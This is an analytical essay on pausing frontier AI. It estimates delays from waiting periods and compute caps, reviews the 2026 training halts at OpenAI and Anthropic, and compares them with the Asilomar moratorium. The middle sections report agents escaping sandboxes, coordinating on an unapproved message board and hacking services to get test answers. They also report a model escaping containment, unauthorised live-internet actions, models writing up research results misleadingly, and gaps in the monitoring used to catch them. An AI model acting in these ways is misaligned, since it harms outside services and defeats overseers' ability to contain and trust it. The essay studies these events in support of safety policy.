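| One six-week halt to pretraining | Lifland | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | Lifland | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day waiting period | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Lifland | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to nearly all white-collar work |
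| 60-day waiting period | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | Larsen and Dean | About a year to the intelligence explosion, the rapid progress expected once AI improves itself |

Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves, so their agreement with Lifland helps check the arithmetic but not the assumptions. The comparison favours the later rows because the pretraining halt happens once, while the other rules stay in force. Lifland also generously assumes that the 60 to 90 day period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

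Even so, a halt to pretraining alone would cause very little delay because almost everything else would continue. Researchers could still run experiments with the help of the best AI they have, and train existing base models further with RL. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss (the error in predicting text, which perplexity also measures), but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from RL. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's record shows little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time. Lifland thinks the estimated delay of two or three days is slightly too low, but even three times as much would be only about a week.

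During a waiting period, AI researchers can't use the newest model. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model makes research 1.6 times as fast as people working alone and the new one makes it 1.7 times as fast. A 14-day wait then delays research by less than one day. If AI did most of the research and the figures were 6 and 10, the same wait would delay it by more than five days. The delays also compound, because a delay to one model postpones its use in developing the next. This is probably why the delay to the later milestone is about twice the delay to the earlier one.

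A 60 to 90 day waiting period adds roughly 1.5 to 3 months between the full automation of AI research and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. If Bostrom is right that safety work is most productive once a very capable system exists, those months are more useful than the same time today. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer lag, of perhaps nine months, partly because it postpones the moment when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals.

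The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's 14 days almost absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. If all research stopped during each 14-day wait, the waits would add 12 weeks. Gould and Bostock found a delay of 37 days, less than half as long, because research continues during the waits.

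### Why a compute cap does more

Nearly every part of AI research uses chips, so a cap on computing power slows nearly all of it at once. The limit in Larsen and Dean's proposal covers running experiments, preparing data, training more capable models and running AI that helps with any of these. Their example company spends 64% of its computing power on this work, and a 15% cap would cut that by more than three quarters.

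A separate estimate gives a similar answer. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a company with 3.5 times its rival's computing power might do research about 1.9 times as fast. The gain is smaller than the advantage in computing power because researchers cannot usefully run all their experiments at once. If the same relationship holds in reverse, going from 64% to 15% would roughly halve the speed of research. Work that would have taken all of 2027 would then take about two years, a delay of about one year.

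So the cap delays full automation of AI research by about as much time as was left when the cap began. If full automation were only six months away, halving the speed of progress would delay it by about six months. Caps are therefore much more useful early, while waiting periods become more useful as AI takes over the research. Two of the forecasters rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both (elifland and romeo, 2026, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*).

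Some models leave out the feedback from AI to research that drives the AI Futures Project's forecasts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself faster and faster without extra hardware. In its model, if computing power grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. A cap would cut research computing once rather than slow its growth permanently, so the eventual delay would be roughly the time the company took to regain its old level. If the company's computing power tripled every year (an invented rate), the delay would be about 16 months. The two approaches give fairly similar estimates of the delay from a cap, despite their different assumptions about self-improvement.

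Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is more doubtful that caps alone would do much to hold back improvements to pretraining. (This is not the Barnett who warned about indefinite pauses.) He catalogued 36 such improvements used in the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation it took to develop each. Among those that took significant resources, the computation needed doubled every year. If that continues, a cap should be harder to work around in future than in the past.

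Larsen and Dean published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they are "not very confident in any given detail". Their estimate also assumes that auditors can tell capabilities research from other work. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to agree on something more durable. Of these rules, only the cap comes close to providing the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for from pacing.

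To convert these delays into risk, suppose again that the risk of catastrophe is 20% and halves with every three years of usable safety work. A delay of three days would lower it by about 0.04 percentage points, a delay of 126 days would lower it to 18.5%, and a delay of a year would lower it to 15.9%. A waiting period would also let people examine each model before it influences the next, a benefit these figures leave out.

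Safety research can also be increased without a delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking computing power from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. If enough computing power goes to safety early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research did less than one percentage point better. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, by contrast, most of the freed chips go to customers. Gan's result depends on an assumed rate at which computing power used for safety research lowers risk, and nobody has measured that rate. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge a policy only by how many months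 of delay it produces.

### How much AI already speeds up research

A waiting period works by withholding AI's help, so it achieves little if that help is small. The best evidence on its size comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It tentatively credited AI with around 80% of the current acceleration.

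The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Even so, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their AI Futures Project model had put the chance of so large a speedup by November at under 4%. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for full automation of AI research was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July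 2027 and the middle of 2028. They now all think full automation will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

The forecasters looked for the mistake in their model but came to no strong conclusion. Discarding the simulations that don't fit is a reasonable way to update a forecast, but it doesn't explain why so few fitted. The estimated delays come from the same account of how AI speeds up research, so they deserve less confidence too.

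METR may also have mistaken gains from reinforcement learning (RL) for the effect of AI's help with research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on a broad index of capabilities became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with RL to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from large-scale RL a year later than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* offers some support for this, finding that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. If nostalgebraist is right, AI helps with research less than METR thinks, and a waiting period would buy less time.

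A direct test of AI models as researchers also gave a modest result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after correcting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote up their results misleadingly.

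This does not contradict METR, because AI can make a human team much faster by writing code and running experiments while still being poor at choosing what to try. But the forecasting model depends on AI soon becoming good at the whole job. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper did better but still failed to match it, so they also had trouble carrying out a known idea. The test covered a single research problem, and Owen and Bye stress that AI is improving exceptionally fast.

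### Measuring the overhang

A pause buys less time if progress jumps when it ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, such a jump requires that the restriction end suddenly and that developers be able to catch up to roughly where they would have been without it.

OpenAI may have accidentally tested something like a pause. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. One possible reason is that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research. However, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and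 used chips that had become available in the meantime. On this account, most of the catching up took five or six months.

This is the closest thing to a measured overhang, but it is far from conclusive. The commenter doesn't claim to know that the explanation is true, and the sample of code is small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, although Mowshowitz doubts it. Two broad capability indices also show no break similar to the jump in pretraining, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. So a company may catch up quickly in one ingredient of AI progress without its models suddenly becoming much more capable.

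The same data are some evidence that a pretraining halt matters more now than it used to. At the recent rate, OpenAI's loss falls as much in six weeks as it did in nearly ten months before 2026. The estimate of two or three days therefore seems a little low, as Lifland suspects, but only if better pretraining keeps producing much better models.

A short halt should create only a small overhang. If chips and algorithms keep improving at their usual rates, the same budget would buy about 16% more training after six weeks and between 3.5 and 4 times as much after a year. A compute cap would reduce the one-year figure, since researchers with fewer chips for experiments would find fewer improvements.

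Such averages may understate the value of ideas that researchers save up. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a LessWrong post, reports experiments in which new algorithms improved efficiency more in larger models. An idea from a small experiment during a pause could therefore be worth more once the largest runs resume. If models stay the same size during a pause, some of the usual gains would also be delayed.

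Hardware might limit the jump when a pause ends. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger computing projects take longer to complete and that investors will want to see returns before each new expansion. A company that stopped building data centres during a pause could not quickly build the ones it had skipped. But under a compute cap, the company keeps its chips and uses them for customers. It could move them back to research within days if the cap ended suddenly, so a cap could leave the largest overhang even though it buys the most time. Raising the cap in steps would avoid this.

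### What would show the estimates wrong

Nobody will be able to check the smallest estimates by watching when models arrive, because a delay of three days, or even two weeks, is too short to distinguish from ordinary delays. Researchers could still learn something from Anthropic's 14-day waiting period by comparing how fast its teams work with the old model and with the new one. If the new model speeds up their work a lot straight away, the old one is not "only slightly behind", and a waiting period delays progress by more than Gould and Bostock think.

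The estimate for a compute cap is easier to test because the effect should be large. If a company cut capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 15% and its models kept improving at the old rate for six months or more, that would mean research depends much less on computing power than both Parrack and the AI Futures Project believe. The test would have to compare the company with others, since the whole industry might speed up or slow down at the same time.

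The dispute over AI's help with research could be settled sooner. If Anthropic's acceleration was a one-time gain from RL, its progress should continue at about the present rate. If AI is causing the acceleration, the rate should keep rising during 2027, and OpenAI should speed up a second time without another invention as important as reasoning models. Epoch AI plans to expand its test and repeat it with newer models. If, by the end of 2027, those models still can't match a human invention they haven't seen, the forecast that AI will have taken over AI research by then is almost certainly wrong.

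## Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI halted part of its frontier training twice in 2026. Anthropic did so once and later postponed pretraining its next model. All four halts were partial, and the three that have ended each lasted several weeks at most, but they are the closest thing to direct evidence of what happens when a leading AI company pauses training.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
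|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Attack on Hugging Face; hacking ability of a new model | RL on models meant for release, and the largest planned RL run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Two incidents reported in late July | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training of the most capable models | Until 1 October, about six days after the announcement |
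| Anthropic, winter | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | From November to at least January |

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's first halt

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when they broke out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. The agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. This was the swarm that alarmed Amodei. The agents also hacked four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

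Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, looked into the attack for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had cooperated through an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than its findings. They also note that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board as early as late May.

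OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let the work resume one piece at a time. It got a second reason for caution in early August, when tests of Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, showed a large jump in hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the rulebook it had published in 2023. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the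 right safeguards. OpenAI was following a rule it had written years before the model existed, so this was partly a conditional pause of the kind some theorists prefer.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the full extent of the halt on 18 August. The company had stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check how the models behaved, a method that works only if small runs predict large ones. Other research and work on customer products continued.

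OpenAI used the time mainly for security engineering. It put stronger sandboxes around any work that ran model-written code, cut more of that work off from the internet, and used its own models to attack the new defences. It also extended its monitoring beyond the work it considered riskiest. Detectors now check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to stop the run if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

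This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches, which is much less than 20% of the company's total. If a company used 30% of its chips to run such models (an invented figure), monitoring would take another 6%. The halt ended after a few weeks, but the monitoring continues every day, so over a year the safeguards may well cost more than the pause did. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a total. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing power for investigating the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. This estimate excludes the delayed training and the engineers' time.

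OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gives these details and confirms that Astra was at the Critical level. In it, OpenAI promised to release Astra "soon", with its most advanced hacking abilities available only to a small group of testers at first. By mid-November, Epoch AI was testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. So the halt delayed Astra by weeks, and customers got a model with more restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

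OpenAI concluded from later testing that the safeguards already in its public products would have stopped the July attack. *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), 凤凰网科技's Chinese account of a Bloomberg story, reports that the agents had been running without those safeguards because OpenAI was relying on the sandbox. OpenAI therefore had an easy answer in August to Amodei's question of what anyone would do with extra time, because there were known protections it had not applied to its own research.

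### The September escape

On 20 September, 23 days into the largest run, another model, used for internal research, escaped a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a kill switch failed. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration error that gave the model limited internet access. OpenAI contained the model and again stopped training its most capable models.

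OpenAI announced this halt hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also said it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

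During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training environments. After the July attack, it had closed many of the connections between those environments and the internet but kept some for logging, measurement and checking identities. The agents found flaws in almost all of the remaining services. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. It intends to keep the block until it considers its other safeguards good enough.

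These results reflect poorly on the August halt. OpenAI had described network controls designed to prevent a single compromised service from letting a model reach the internet. It had only begun to apply some of them, so the design may have been sound but not fully implemented. In that case, though, the company restarted its largest run too early, or at least before securing the rest of its research environment.

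The agents' search during the September halt found real flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool used by a great deal of web software. Brotli's developers have since released a fixed version. OpenAI could have run the same search without stopping its training. But the halt kept the company's most capable models from training in the affected environments while the flaws were unfixed, which directly lowered the risk, if only for a few days.

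### Anthropic's partial halt

In July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after this and a second incident. Anthropic's explanation was that Mythos 5 initially believed it was in a simulation and continued to believe this after encountering evidence that it wasn't.

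The company built a system that scans a model's actions as it works, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape and alerts a person. It also cut most of the outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. About 150 product engineers also moved to security work, starting in April, months before the halt. Some of the improvement would have happened without the halt, but outsiders can't tell how much.

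The way Anthropic's pause became public is a reason for caution about relying on companies' own accounts. On 19 August, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused too. Its pause followed incidents reported in late July and lasted several weeks, so it may have been under way when the company made that claim.

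The halt was also a change from February, when Anthropic withdrew an earlier pledge to pause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Anthropic argued then that the world becomes less safe if one company stops while its rivals continue. That argument is much stronger against a long halt than a short one, because a company that stops for three weeks and decides for itself when to restart gives up very little of its lead.

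Some people in the industry credited the halts to *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement that employees of the leading companies had signed in July. Roon, a well-known AI commentator on X, said the halts might be a success for the statement but wanted the next pause to come before a loss of control. The timing fits, but both companies had also just had alarming security failures, and OpenAI's framework would have required it to slow Astra's development even without the statement.

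### A delay without an incident

OpenAI paused again in September after another escape. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model until at least January, but *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one prompted the decision. Anthropic also adopted its 14-day waiting period for each model that advances the frontier.

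Amodei announced both steps in the same essay in which he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He had just announced a pause in the usual sense of the word, but he was rejecting a halt to AI development as a whole. Anthropic has delayed one stage of work on one model, and its researchers can continue nearly everything else. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. But he thinks the industry has reached the most treacherous part of the journey, where it must "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

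Amodei's argument for Anthropic slowing down alone relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and competition pushes the others to copy it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in that practice. He concedes that this approach works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

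Amodei's position is consistent. He accepts a delay because it is short, covers one stage and leaves Anthropic competitive, but for the same reasons it gains very little time, two or three days by Lifland's estimate. If the delay matters, it is mostly because other companies might copy it, or because Anthropic's staff use the weeks for security work they would not otherwise have done.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the strategy is worth it. He argues that by leading, Anthropic draws its competitors into a race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he considers Anthropic's own practices "still woefully inadequate". He adds that a company in second place can also set an example, as Amodei himself accepts. This seems right, but neither of them has measured how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling behind.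 The test will be whether another company delays a training run without an incident forcing it to. None had done so by early December, although only a few days had passed since the announcement.

### Whether the safeguards improved

OpenAI's own tests suggest a large improvement. In one, it gave models the hardest tasks from the hacking test that had led to the July attack, and planted targets that a model could break into instead of solving its task. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets 56% of the time when tested without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In another test, OpenAI tried to trick the models into helping with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

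However, these figures compare two models, not the same company before and after a halt. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed its pretraining. Most of that work must have come before August. The halt may have helped, but Astra would probably have done much better than its predecessor without it.

A score of zero on the test with planted targets is also a weaker guarantee than it seems. If a model never misbehaves in 300 tests, the result is still statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 1% (the usual rule of thumb is three divided by the number of tests). With 1,200 agents at work, as in July, a 1% rate would mean about 12 agents going after the wrong target, and agents that can exchange messages may recruit others. The estimate also assumes that models behave the same way in tests and in real work. Mythos 5 could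 not reliably tell a simulation from the live internet, so a model might behave well in a test and badly in reality, or the reverse.

There is less outside evidence, and it is less encouraging. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review, carried out earlier in the year, in which they found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that they had not verified the fixes. Anthropic also asked METR to review its incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the halts "a good first step" but told Nolan that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

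Part of the monitoring involves reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Research by Anthropic and others has shown that this text doesn't always reflect what the model is doing. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI knew of the problem and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in this text. That should help, but someone outside the company would have to test it.

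No one can compare OpenAI and Anthropic with similar companies that kept training. Both halted training in the same summer after similar incidents, so neither can serve as a comparison for the other, and the competitors that continued had different models, security and monitoring. Counting incidents before and after a halt would not work either, because a company that watches its models more closely finds more misbehaviour. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing the agents' records. Its agents may have become more dangerous, or the company may simply have found activity it had not looked for before.

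In a fairer test, the same outside team would attack a company's training environment before and after a halt, using the same models and the same amount of effort. If the team escaped in 30 of 100 attempts before the halt and 3 of 100 after, the environment would be much safer. To find out whether the halt was responsible, the team would also need to test a company that did similar security work without stopping. Such a company might do almost as well, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic needed to stop all training to fix its sandboxes. In that case, the halts would have lowered risk mainly by keeping dangerous models switched off until the fixes were ready.

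The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies can stop, even during intense competition and while reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Both companies used the time for necessary work. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, and the companies chose what to stop. A six-month halt covering every developer would go much further.

### When to start again

OpenAI set different kinds of conditions for its two restarts. In August, it wanted to validate its safeguards and establish "more evidence of alignment" before going ahead with its largest run, but it did not announce how much evidence would be enough. In October, it restarted with internet access blocked. The second condition is cruder but much easier to check, because an inspector can try to reach the internet from inside the training environment. Blocking access can also protect against a misaligned model, but only if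 the block holds, and OpenAI's containment had already failed twice since July.

A condition for restarting training is more useful if the company publishes it before the halt begins and someone outside the company judges whether the company has met it. Otherwise, the people under the most pressure to restart decide what counts as safe. Adler similarly asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions.

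Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, could act as the judges. Amodei proposed them in September as the first step of his plan for pacing, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has recommended similar steps for the whole industry, and Amodei now wants legislation to require them. An evaluator already inside OpenAI in September could have tested the company's fixes before training resumed on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research published their findings three weeks after the restart and still had not checked the fixes.

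Even with access, an evaluator who thinks a restart is premature can tell the company, and perhaps the public, but cannot stop the run unless a contract or law allows it. The company may also control what the evaluator publishes, as Anthropic did when it redacted evidence from METR's October assessment. Redaction may be reasonable for commercial secrets, but for a decision to restart, the public would need at least a clear verdict from the evaluator that the company could not edit.

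On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a shared standard in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Its two principles are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, as Pachocki proposed. A perplexity of 8 means that a model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, and developers might agree, for instance, to stop at 6.

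A perplexity limit has a practical advantage over tests of dangerous abilities, because developers can calculate perplexity repeatedly during pretraining and could stop at an agreed number without first finishing a model that might be dangerous. But perplexity would not help them decide when to start again. For that, they would have to agree on what counts as sufficient safeguards. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the proposal, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since companies could agree on a number and publish it, but the limit would not restrain them much if they could move it whenever they approached it.

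Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he raised three objections. The first, which Pachocki had already conceded, was that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. The second was that it is easy to game. For example, a company could make a model slightly worse at predicting the text used for the measurement while improving it at everything else.

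Kaplan's last objection, that companies barred from improving their pretraining will put more effort into RL, is the most serious given what happened in 2026. Both OpenAI and Anthropic traced the summer's misbehaviour partly to RL, which can teach a model to cheat for a high score. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore push companies towards the kind of training that had just gone wrong. It also would not have triggered OpenAI's first halt, because the company stopped in response to what its agents did and how well Astra could hack. Developers could still use perplexity as a warning sign, alongside tests of dangerous abilities and repeated attempts by outsiders to break out of the training environment.

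## Research moratoria in biology and nuclear testing

The AI halts of 2026 are too recent for anyone to know what they changed. Scientists and governments have also halted dangerous work in other fields, and those halts ended long enough ago for participants and historians to judge the results.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | H5N1 bird flu, 2012–13 | Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Nuclear tests, 1958–61 |
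|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | Work making H5N1 spread more easily between mammals | US funding for work that could make certain viruses more dangerous | Test explosions |
| Who agreed | Scientists worldwide, at the request of 11 Americans | 39 flu researchers | The US government | The US, the Soviet Union and Britain |
| Planned length | Until a conference in early 1975 | 60 days | Until a new policy existed | Tied to treaty talks |
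| Actual length | 7 months | 12 months | 38 months | 34 months |
| Learned or built meanwhile | Plans for weakened bacteria, a scale of containment | National safety reviews | A risk-benefit analysis, a review procedure | No agreement on inspections |
| What followed | US guidelines in 1976, later relaxed | Research resumed, with new US funding rules | Funding resumed, with extra review | Both sides tested again, then a partial ban in 1963 |

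### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result in bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some feared that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year, when the halt could be reconsidered.

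Everyone observed the halt. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk. Containment ranged from lab coats and a ban on eating at the lowest level to air locks and showers at the highest. A few experiments still had to wait, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The most useful idea at the meeting was to breed bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

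The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in July 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the middle grade of biological containment required bacteria of which only one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

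The halt itself probably reduced risk very little, because the danger turned out to be small. Paul Berg and Maxine Singer, who helped organise Asilomar, wrote twenty years later in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists had done millions of these experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Imperiale and Casadevall, in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025), call Asilomar a remarkable success but consider the fears "greatly overstated".

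Nobody could have known this from the seven-month halt. In 1975, Berg and colleagues still listed basic unknowns, such as how well laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world. The reassuring evidence came later, largely from experiments done under containment. The halt gave biologists time to agree on rules, which would have mattered a great deal if the fears had been right, but it gave them little evidence about the hazard. This supports the critics of an AI pause who say that safety research needs new systems to study. It also supports restarting under strict conditions and relaxing them as evidence comes in.

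The halt had modest drawbacks. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later called it "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how the later rules redirected research in the race to clone the insulin gene. Biogen could clone only rat genes, in a maximum-containment laboratory in Britain. Its rival Genentech built an artificial insulin gene from chemicals, which put the work outside the guidelines, and won the race in 1978. At the University of California, San Francisco, researchers used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified and kept working with the results after discovering the breach. Yi reports that an observer in one laboratory there found that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

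Genentech's switch to an artificial gene resembles the shift to RL that Kaplan expects if a rule limits pretraining. The artificial gene was probably safer, since it could not carry an unknown virus. RL is a much less reassuring substitute after the summer of 2026.

### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore opened the Asilomar conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and biological weapons. The organisers considered inviting the biologist Ethan Signer, who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research, but decided against it. Berg and Singer confirm that the organisers left out ethics on purpose, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications were still speculative. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees Asilomar's legacy as scientists' self-regulation more than any particular rule.

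The more serious omission was weapons, which the scientists had agreed not to discuss. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that people thought the new Biological Weapons Convention had largely settled the matter. But Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, quotes Baltimore telling the conference that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare". The Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to develop such weapons. The accidents that the scientists spent the conference discussing did not happen.

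A broader agenda would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme, which continued after the convention came into force a month later. It might also have prevented any agreement at Asilomar. Still, people who plan an AI pause around keeping models from escaping could make the same mistake by neglecting how governments and companies intend to use models that stay under control.

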